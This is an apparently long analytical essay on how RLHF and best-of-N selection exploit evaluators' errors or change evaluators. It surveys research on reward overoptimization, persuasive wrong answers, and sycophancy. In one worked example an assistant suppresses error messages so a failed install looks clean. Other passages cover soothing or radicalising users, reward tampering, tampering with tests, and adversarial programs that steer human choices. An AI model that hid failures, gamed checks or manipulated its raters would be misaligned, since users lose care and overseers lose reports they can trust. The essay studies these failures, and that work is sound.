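Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its preferences served to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimized answers against the small models and checked how the large one scored them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

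best-of-N: gain in quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d(α − β log d)

"Quality" here means the large model's score, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. In both cases quality rises and then falls. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterward.

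Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell off more slowly. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. Using a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion did not make overoptimization worse. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

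These models are all small and old, but later work has found much the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is close to optimal in how often its answers win comparisons, if developers choose N well. If N is too large, best-of-N increasingly picks answers on which the learned reward and the true reward disagree. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same drift towards overrated candidates in models that control robots.

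Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the human, and the reward models that learned from it had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The team trained them on up to 300,000 comparisons and tried values of N up to 8,192. In theory and, as far as they tested it, in practice, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

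√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization has nothing more to draw on and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes extra feedback a slow remedy. If the relation held exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test their formula with human preferences or by actually training a policy.

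The decline is not universal. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, making 65 combinations, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 combinations, high scores still went with correct answers. In the other six, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. In the worst case, the highest-scoring of 32 answers was correct 17 percentage points less often than a single random answer. These results are encouraging for moderate selection on tasks of this kind, but we can't tell from 32 samples what would happen with thousands.

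None of these experiments measures how people's own mistakes affect the result. Gao and colleagues counted an answer as good if the large reward model scored it highly, so their curves show how badly a small model imitates the large one under optimization, not how often the large one is wrong. They acknowledge this and give OpenAI's robot hand, which only appeared to grasp the object, as an example of what their setup leaves out. A reward model that imitated the raters perfectly would have rewarded that robot too. This is a serious gap for the claim about manipulation, which concerns answers that fool people.

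### An invented example

The same reasoning applies to a human evaluator, but the result depends on which answers that person overrates. Suppose that before training, 50% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and the evaluator scores them 0.8. Another 49% are wrong and unpersuasive, and score 0.3. The last 1% are wrong but persuasive, and score 0.9. The numbers are made up, and the only assumption that matters is that the evaluator slightly prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one.

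RLHF with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/t) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here t is the strength of the penalty, written as λ in the training formula, so a smaller t means stronger optimization.

| | Correct | Wrong and plain | Wrong and persuasive | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 |
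| Training with t = 0.1 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Training with t = 0.02 | 25% | under 1% | 75% | 0.87 |
| No correct answers available, before training | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.31 |
| No correct answers available, t = 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.78 |

At t = 0.1 the training mostly succeeds. Plain wrong answers have almost disappeared, and the share of correct answers is about as high as any setting of the penalty can make it. Persuasive wrong answers are five times as common as before, but still rare. When t falls to 0.02, they outnumber the correct answers. Their lead of 0.1 in score multiplies their odds against correct answers by 2.7 at t = 0.1, but by 148 at t = 0.02, which is more than enough to overcome their initial 50-to-1 disadvantage. Average approval rises throughout, so a developer who watched only approval would think the model was still improving.

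If the question is too hard for the model to produce any correct answers, mild optimization is enough for persuasive wrong answers to dominate. They compete only with plain wrong answers, which score far lower, so they reach 80% at the same setting that worked well before. Average approval more than doubles even though none of the answers are correct. This is probably the more worrying case in practice, since developers often want to train models on tasks that the models can't yet do well and that people find hard to check.

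Best-of-N behaves similarly in this example. The share of correct answers peaks at 93% when N is 6, then falls to 50% when N is about 69 and to 37% when N is 100.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule that covers the example. The ideal solution makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers with that behaviour have a higher average value of exp(score/t), under the starting model, than answers without it. When optimization is weak, comparing average scores is enough. Wrong answers in the example average 0.31 and correct ones 0.8, so weak optimization makes wrong answers rarer. As t shrinks, the exponential gives the few highest scores more weight. Below about t = 0.026, the persuasive 1% outweigh everything else, and wrong answers become more common than before training, the opposite of what a developer would predict from average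 scores alone.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the shift is small when the starting model almost never produces the behaviour. If one in a million of its answers were persuasive but wrong, instead of one in a hundred, such answers would still make up only about 0.03% at t = 0.02.

The calculation uses only the share and score of each kind of answer and the strength of the penalty. It does not include the evaluator's beliefs or feelings, or any intent to persuade, so the argument works without intent but cannot establish manipulation by itself. If the top-scoring 1% were wrong answers that were merely long, or that contained a phrase the reward model happened to overrate, every number in the table would stay the same. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator never changes and judges the whole of what happened, though people often judge only part of it.

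### Whether training finds the highest-scoring answers

Perfect training would reach the ideal solution, but real training may stop well short of it, and some theoretical results depend heavily on how far a system gets. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. They find that limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

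A model trained on approval need not pursue approval in this sense. Alex Turner argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce a system that tries to maximize its reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to a well-scored answer. This leaves open what the model ends up caring about, if anything. A doctor may have spent years training for exams and still care about her patients, rather than about finding the answers her examiners would have overrated the most.

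Turner accepts that models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing a test's expected outputs straight into a program, but distinguishes this from seeking the score for its own sake. As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step into altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The error-selection argument still holds despite this objection, because it does not depend on the model wanting approval. If the doctor's examiners overrated confident answers, she may leave medical school sounding more certain than she should, even if she cares only about her patients. In a way, Turner's account of reward supports the claim that manipulation can arise without intent, since it explains how a score can shape behaviour without becoming a goal. But it does undermine the idea that a model searches for its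 evaluator's worst blind spot, and it gives a reason to doubt that results like those of Marklund and colleagues apply to today's chatbots.

Some people think current models are closer to seeking reward than Turner suggests. In a reply to Turner's post, one reader wrote that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to be trying to "solve the task", meaning something closer to what training scores than to what people intended, which can include tampering with tests. The reader agreed that this was evidence against pure reward optimizers, but thought training might still produce systems that partly seek whatever it favours. Turner has also moved toward this view since 2022, partly because language models have already been trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

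Limited exploration is a harder problem for the error-selection argument. A policy learns only from the answers it produces. If a convincing falsehood has a starting probability of one in a million, and training samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears. Training then can't reinforce it, even if the evaluator would have scored it highly.

Kwa and colleagues give some evidence for this. They used a program to search for text that one of their reward models would score unusually high. The best text it found was so improbable that using it in one answer out of a hundred would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.026. They also point out that the catastrophic policies in their theorems are only some of the many policies that score well, and that which one a model ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

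However, the search program could pick any string of tokens, even a very odd one, whereas persuasive prose is ordinary text. Models learn from text full of confident mistakes, sales talk and flattery, so they produce some of all three before anyone trains them on approval. Limited exploration protects much better against strange outputs that exploit a reward model than against the ordinary ways people fool one another.

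Training can also reach a rare answer in stages. Suppose a convincing falsehood needs six features, such as a confident tone and an invented statistic, and each appears independently in one answer out of ten. All six then appear together in one answer out of a million. But if each feature raises the score a little on its own, training can make each one common separately, and once each appears in 90% of answers, 53% of answers have all six. Reinforcement learning can do this because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, whereas best-of-N only chooses among answers from the unchanged model. If the features raise the score only in combination, there is no such gradual path, and the objection still holds. Theory cannot settle which case applies to a given evaluator.

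Turner's point about models' goals makes no difference to best-of-N, because ordinary software picks the answer by comparing scores. The number of samples, N, still limits what this search can find. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw in the top-scoring fraction δ of answers has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. If the evaluator badly overrates one answer in 10,000 and ranks it above all the others, best-of-32 picks such an answer only about 0.3% of the time, while best-of-10,000 usually picks one. A developer who tested the evaluator with 32 samples per question would be unlikely to notice the problem.

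## Exploiting an evaluator's errors and influencing the evaluator

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator never changes. People do change, though, and a chatbot's replies are among the things that change them. To allow for this, write a rating as r(x, s), where x is the output and s is the evaluator's state when they start reading it: their beliefs, mood, preferences and anything else that affects their judgment. Let s₀ be their state before the model had any effect on them. The amount by which they overrate an output then splits into two parts:

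rating − true quality = [r(x, s₀) − true quality] + [r(x, s) − r(x, s₀)]

When an evaluator scores an output higher than it deserves, the surplus can have two parts. The first is the error the evaluator would have made anyway, and a model that wins approval through it is exploiting an error. The second comes from a change in the evaluator. If the model's earlier outputs caused that change, the model has won approval by influencing the evaluator. Suppose a chatbot's reply deserves 4 points out of 10. A user would have given it 5 on her first day with the chatbot, but gives it 9 after two months of talking to it. Of the 5 surplus points, 1 comes from her original error and 4 from the change in her.

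Error exploitation is easy to see when a rater judges English translations from Finnish but can't read Finnish. A fluent translation that leaves out an awkward sentence gets a high rating because the rater can't notice the omission. The rater had this weakness before seeing any translations, and seeing them doesn't change it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of evaluator influence. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. She rates the assistant highly at the end because she has stopped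 minding what it did, not because she is mistaken about it.

### A test for the hard cases

A single persuasive answer is harder to classify. A man asks a chatbot about a grinding noise from his car, and it gives him a confident but wrong explanation of why the noise is harmless. He had no opinion beforehand, but he believes the explanation and rates it highly. The answer exploited his existing weakness for confident explanations, but it also gave him the false belief that led to the high rating.

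One way to tell exploiting an evaluator's errors from influencing the evaluator is to ask whether the same evaluator, in their earlier state, would still approve of the output. The answer would convince the man again if he were returned to the moment before he asked. His mistake is a fixed response to a certain kind of text, so the answer counts as error exploitation, and the mathematics of a fixed evaluator applies to it. But Alice, as she was on the day she asked for help, would be appalled by the assistant's cheerful reply to a fast-food order, so her later approval depended on what the assistant had done to her in between.

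This test counts fewer effects as influence than everyday speech does. Praise that lifts a reader's mood just long enough to raise one rating counts as exploiting a disposition she already had. Most people would still say it influenced her, and Pepp and her co-authors hold a view on which it can still be manipulation. The distinction is useful because an effect that ends with the rating leaves the evaluator as good a judge as before, while a lasting effect carries over into later ratings. One answer can both exploit an evaluator's error and influence him. Once the man believes that grinding noises are harmless, he is more likely to approve the next answer that agrees and less likely to approve a correct one.

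A failed test does not mean that the change was bad. After ten lessons from a tutoring program, a student will approve of a proof he could not have understood beforehand. The test also cannot be run directly, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state. The nearest practical substitute is to show the same output to similar people who have not been talking to the model. This comparison also accounts for changes the model did not cause, since Alice might have lost interest in her diet anyway.

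### Changing what the evaluator sees

A model can also change the evidence an evaluator sees rather than the evaluator's judgment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one of its examples, an assistant installs graphics card drivers on a user's computer, then CUDA, a package for running programs on the card. The human who rates the assistant sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log.

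Suppose installing the drivers is worth 1 point to the human and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose also that a human who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried to install it and that it hid a failure. With the drivers installed, a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the human rates it −4. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but the human rates it −2, the average of −5 and the 1 point for installing only the drivers. Hiding the failure therefore raises the rating by 2 points even though it makes the outcome 1 point worse.

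The table gives the average values for these numbers, and for a second setting in which attempts rarely succeed and the human is very suspicious of silence.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
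| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, favours the policy with the highest apparent value, provided that the same events always look the same to the human. In the 50% setting, it therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. They call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the new policy has a higher apparent value than a reference policy and the human overestimates its results by more on average. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

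In the other setting, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, because installing CUDA fails nine times out of ten. But the log then shows nothing about CUDA, and the suspicious human assumes that a failure was hidden. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, with full logging, because only this shows the human that nothing was hidden. This is called *overjustification*. The human underestimates this policy's results by less than the best policy's, but their true value is lower.

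Neither definition refers to intent. The main theorem is that when RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, and doesn't rate the truly best policy equally highly, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on simple accounting:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If one policy looks better than another but is worse, the human either overestimates the worse policy more than the better one or underestimates it less. This result also applies to training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

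In the example, hiding errors stops being advantageous only when the human is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained small reward models on a simulated human's choices, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. Telling the learning algorithm what the human could not see produced the best policy in three of four test cases, but not in the 50% setting. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal how the human values those two outcomes separately.

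The simulated human never becomes more suspicious, however often the assistant hides a failure. At the other extreme, Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew which policy produced the log would not be fooled on average. Real users fall somewhere in between, and someone who finds two broken installations behind clean logs will presumably trust the next clean log less. The theory fits best when people give their ratings before they find out what happened, as users of a simulated booking assistant did in the experiments of Williams and colleagues.

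Under the test of rating afresh, hiding errors counts as exploiting the evaluator's mistake, because the human would approve of the same log again. But the human need not be careless or irrational to make this mistake. A fifty-fifty guess about a silent log is quite reasonable, and the assistant made the log silent.

### Diagrams of influence

Whether training gives a model an incentive to change its evaluator depends on how the rating is produced. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such questions with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show possible causal effects among a system's decision, its objective and other variables. Arrows into the decision instead show what information the system has. The paper's example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and a longer path runs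 from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can affect its objective through that variable. The recommender can have one over the user's opinions, because they lie on a path from its decision to its objective.

To isolate this route, they consider how many clicks an ordinary post would get from a user who held the opinions a different post would have produced. This keeps the post fixed and changes only the user's opinions, just as the second bracket in the formula for overrating keeps the reply fixed and changes the evaluator's state.

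A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has the same diagram, with replies in place of posts and the user's state in place of opinions. If separate annotators rate the replies, the path through the user's own rating disappears. But the user's state can still affect the ratings if annotators read the whole conversation, because a user whom the chatbot has charmed will write warmer messages, which may make the replies look better. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can lead to different diagrams, so a developer can compare them for risky paths before training anything.

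A missing path in a diagram rules an incentive out, but a path does not prove that a system has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they use the diagrams to study reward tampering, meaning inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. They distinguish it from gaming, in which an agent gets unintended reward from a process that it leaves intact.

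In their account, an agent tampers by changing either the reward function (or the feedback that trains it) or the information about the world that reaches the reward function. The incomplete Finnish translation would be gaming rather than tampering. Soothing Alice tampers with feedback, and hiding an error message tampers with information. This division therefore counts the hidden error as influence, but the test of rating afresh does not. The word "inappropriate" is important because good teaching also changes a student's later feedback. For the reward function, they say that a change is tampering when it breaks the conditions under which the user expected the reward to match the intended task.

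### Whose approval counts

An instruction to maximize approval is incomplete if the evaluator can change, because the same person may approve of something at one time and condemn it at another. Carroll and colleagues describe this with a reward function R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects their evaluations. The developer has to choose, knowingly or not, which cognitive state to use for the evaluation.

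A recommender system that adds up clicks scores each moment by the person's state at that moment. Another option is to let the person judge everything at the end. Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF near this option, because annotators compare answers after reading them. They argue that judging at the end doesn't restrict how a system produces the final opinion, since only that opinion counts. They consider a persuasive answer to be influence even within one step, because they treat reading it as a change of state. Under the test of rating afresh, reading is part of the judgment. The man with the noisy car gives the same rating on either description, but only the test distinguishes his case from Alice's.

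A third possibility is to use the person's original state throughout, as the test does. Later opinions then don't count, so a system gains nothing by making them more favorable, but Carroll and colleagues show that this approach can still go wrong. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking when the system learns his preferences, so it goes on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition makes him one, and he turns out to hate the life. His original state thus rewarded a change that he later judged to have left him worse off.

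Each of the eight objectives compared either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, the system does best by doing nothing. Comparing a rating with the evaluator's earlier judgment is therefore a reasonable way to detect influence, but a poor training objective.

### The optimization horizon

The incentive to influence people also depends on the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps over which training adds up reward when judging a course of action. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, exposing him loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. With any horizon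 longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him, even though the original Bob would never want to see such material.

They prove a general version for a person whom the system can change only once, and permanently. If the system could get a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step. A longer horizon also lets the system learn slower methods, because it can't learn a ten-step way of changing someone's mind if it is trained on only three steps at a time.

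Lengthening the horizon sometimes removes an incentive, though. Clickbait raises engagement at first but erodes the user's trust over time. A recommender system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

A one-step objective, which gives no credit for later ratings, removes the incentive to convert Bob because his first reaction is bad. It leaves the incentive to use influence that increases reward immediately, as clickbait does.

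The learning process may also be less short-sighted than its objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem for algorithms that change their own future data, for example by making users easier to predict. They call an incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour the incentive favours, and hidden if the learner would not. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

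In one experiment, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point on the current turn and raised it by a whole point on the next. The objective counted only the current turn, so the agent should have learned to defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then tried population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, this often produced cooperators. By the time the method compared scores, a learner that had been cooperating was receiving the points from its earlier cooperation, so the method copied it.

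Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also went wrong without any such competition. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action has usually cooperated on the previous turn when it cooperates on this one, so the method credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one.

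Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Population-based training raised its accuracy faster. It also shifted readers' interests faster and further, but only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. They wrote the simulation so that showing an article increases interest in its topic. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how far real readers' interests would drift, but it does show that a developer can bring out an incentive without changing the objective.

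A chatbot company could accidentally select for a model that influences its evaluators. Suppose the company trains several versions on ratings of single replies, then keeps the one whose users give the highest ratings after a month. Training rewards each version only for the reply being rated, but selecting on later ratings favours any version that has made its users easier to please.

A policy can influence its evaluators even when training gives it no incentive to do so. For example, a policy that flatters users because they rate flattery highly may also make them less tolerant of criticism later. Training did not reward this effect, but later versions of the policy will learn from the ratings of the users it changed.

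### Evaluators who can no longer notice

Error exploitation and influence need different defences. Giving evaluators better information works against error exploitation. A rater who reads Finnish notices the missing sentence, and a user who sees every error message stops rewarding clean logs. OpenAI's white lines similarly helped the people rating the robot hand, who wanted the right behaviour and only lacked a clear view of it.

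More information would do little for Alice, because she already knows what she is eating and what the assistant told her. New ratings from her could make things worse, because they would train the reward model to give high scores to replies that soothe her. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not release a person from such a state, since the person may keep repeating the preference that the system has locked in. Christiano expected that, for a while, people would notice when a measure had failed and improve it. That remedy is weaker here, because someone whose standards have shifted along with the system's behaviour may see no failure.

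The two problems also have to be detected differently. If a model exploits errors, well-informed raters will disagree with poorly informed ones, which a developer can check for. If a model has changed its users, they may be well informed, unanimous and content. The developer then needs to compare their ratings with those of people the model hasn't affected, or with ratings the same users gave before they started using it. Annotators may provide this comparison, since most of them see scattered answers and have no continuing relationship with the model. The risk of a model changing its users is greatest in a long private conversation with a thumbs-up button, because the user being changed is the only person rating the replies.

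## Searches for stimuli that mislead human perception and choice

Mathematics can show that strong selection finds an evaluator's large errors if they exist, but it can't show whether living evaluators have such errors. Biologists have found some in animals. In the mid-twentieth century, Niko Tinbergen offered nesting birds giant plaster eggs painted bright blue, and the birds preferred sitting on these to sitting on their own. Newly hatched herring gulls beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen and a colleague found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

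Biologists call a dummy a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, if it draws a stronger response than the natural stimuli to which the response is adapted. The preference behind the response may be sensible in nature. A bird that sits on the larger and bluer of two eggs can do well as long as real birds laid both. Giant blue plaster eggs don't occur in nature, so natural selection never weeded out the birds that would choose them. Some people think junk food affects human appetites in the same way, though this is more an analogy than an experimental result.

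Tinbergen built his dummies by hand. In more recent experiments, a program does the designing and keeps whatever changes raise a score.

### Images that excite neurons

Carlos Ponce and colleagues introduced one such method in 2019, and *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested it more widely. A generative network turns lists of numbers into images, which the researchers show to a macaque while recording how strongly a chosen neuron in its visual cortex fires. A genetic algorithm keeps the lists whose images drew the strongest responses, mixes them, makes small random changes and produces the next batch. The program works directly on a living brain and needs no theory of what the neuron does, only its firing rates.

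The search can also go beyond natural images, as Tinbergen did with his eggs. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study with the same kind of generator, many of the possible lists give combinations of curves, spots, colours and textures that resemble no particular object. But experiments on living neurons are slow, so Xiao and Kreiman had to use units in artificial networks as stand-ins to test the method systematically.

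In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) searched for superstimuli for neurons using only a model of them, an artificial network that predicts activity in the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. They synthesized images to drive chosen sites in V4, an intermediate visual area. When they showed the images to monkeys, the sites fired above naturally occurring levels.

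However, an image that strongly excites a neuron need not make the animal see something that isn't there. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes how a single neuron might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. To find out whether a search can mislead people, researchers have to ask people what they see.

### Altered images that shift human judgments

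A program can calculate whether making each pixel of an image slightly brighter or darker would raise an image-recognition network's score for "ostrich", then adjust all the pixels accordingly. The network may then label a school bus an ostrich, while a person still sees a bus. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and for years most assumed that people were immune to them.

An early dispute concerned whether people could make sense of images that fool networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess the network's label, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and depended on the experimenters' choice of images and answer options. One network labelled a fluorescent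 orange curve a volcano. People can easily pick "volcano" if no other option is orange and curved, so Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives such as a lighter and a table lamp. Even when people can guess a network's label, the image has not necessarily misled them.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether altered images made people misidentify what they saw. They altered each image to fool ten neural networks, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and perhaps a brain. They also gave the networks a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. The search used no human responses. Once the images were made, 38 people saw them for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering noise, and pressed a button to say, for example, whether they had seen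 a cat or a dog.

People made more mistakes with the altered images than with the originals. To check that the changes weren't just making the images harder to see, the team also flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it. This leaves about as much visual noise but fools almost no networks. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped pattern than with the unflipped one, and the difference was clear for pets and vegetables but less clear for spiders and snakes. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time.

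The bias in that last test was significant in people's quicker answers but not in their slower ones. This doesn't show that thinking longer removed it, because people may have answered faster when the alteration worked on them. Elsayed and colleagues also say that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, but they offer little direct evidence. For one picture of a spider, they relied on an email survey of 13 participants.

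*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by a team with many of the same members, examined the effect of time more carefully. Given unlimited time, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of strongly altered images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of control images. The team acknowledges that the alterations may simply have hidden parts of the animals.

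The main experiments used much smaller changes and showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side until they chose one. For example, one copy of a picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people tended to choose the one altered towards "cat". When asked about a truck, they tended to choose the other, so they were not just picking the clearer picture. Across about 390 people and four sizes of alteration, the bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance. With the smallest alteration, which changed no colour value by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose as predicted 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time.

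Unlimited viewing did not remove the effect, but the effect was small and the question had no correct answer. People shown a single altered picture and asked what it was made relatively few errors, even with alterations of 16 levels. The alterations mostly influenced choices when people had little other basis for choosing. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a large population. They leave open whether the method could have much more consequential effects, such as making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy.

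In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects by guiding the search with a different kind of network. They trained it on images altered to fool it, which made it resist small alterations. Larger alterations still fool such a network, but they tend to look more meaningful to people. The search again used no human data. Afterwards, 119 people classified images as one of nine kinds of animal, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

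With the largest alterations in the main comparison, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the program aimed for a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of this size, if spread evenly, would change every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. Random changes that large generally don't affect what people see, and changes designed with an ordinary network didn't either.

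The disruption was about as strong when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds as for 100. But 800 milliseconds is still only a glance. It's also debatable how far these people were misled, because someone who reports a bird is not clearly wrong if a program has drawn a faint beak and feathers over a dog. Gaziv and colleagues may have succeeded partly by turning the pictures into poor drawings of other animals. Elsayed and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using changes too small to alter how someone with more time would label the picture.

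People didn't share the weaknesses found by a search guided by an ordinary network, but they did share those found using a more human-like network. By the same logic, outputs that exploit a reward model are more likely to fool people too if the model closely matches human judgment.

### Programs that steer choices

The image experiments measure single responses. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied sequences of choices, where one round can affect the next. Training a program directly on people would have taken far too many games, so they first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in recorded games. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, called an adversary, against the imitation. The adversary played against real people only after this training.

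In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, when their choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square over the game, and it scored a point whenever the player chose the square the researchers had picked as the target. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of payouts.

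In simulated games, the adversary typically began by rewarding choices of the target square. Once the player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player rarely saw them. A player who favours the target is drawing a reasonable conclusion from the rewards she has seen, as is the user who reads a clean installation log in the example from Lang and colleagues.

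The adversary reached 76.4% against the imitation, slightly better than against people. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of a model of people reached only 58.1% against the same imitation. As with images, the tactics worked well only when the search used a good model of its target.

In the second task, people had to press a key when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake.

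The third game lasted ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, returned a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a random strategy.

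Generous early repayments cost the adversary money in those rounds, but people tended to invest more after a good return. Because the adversary was trained on its earnings over the whole game, it could learn to give up money early for larger investments later. Carroll and colleagues describe this long-horizon effect. The strategy also counts as influencing a person, rather than only exploiting an existing error, because the adversary's earlier moves changed how much the investor was willing to risk.

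The participants were playing for cents and did not know that a program was steering them. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether a warning or a pause to think would have helped, and the task with the shapes left no time for either.

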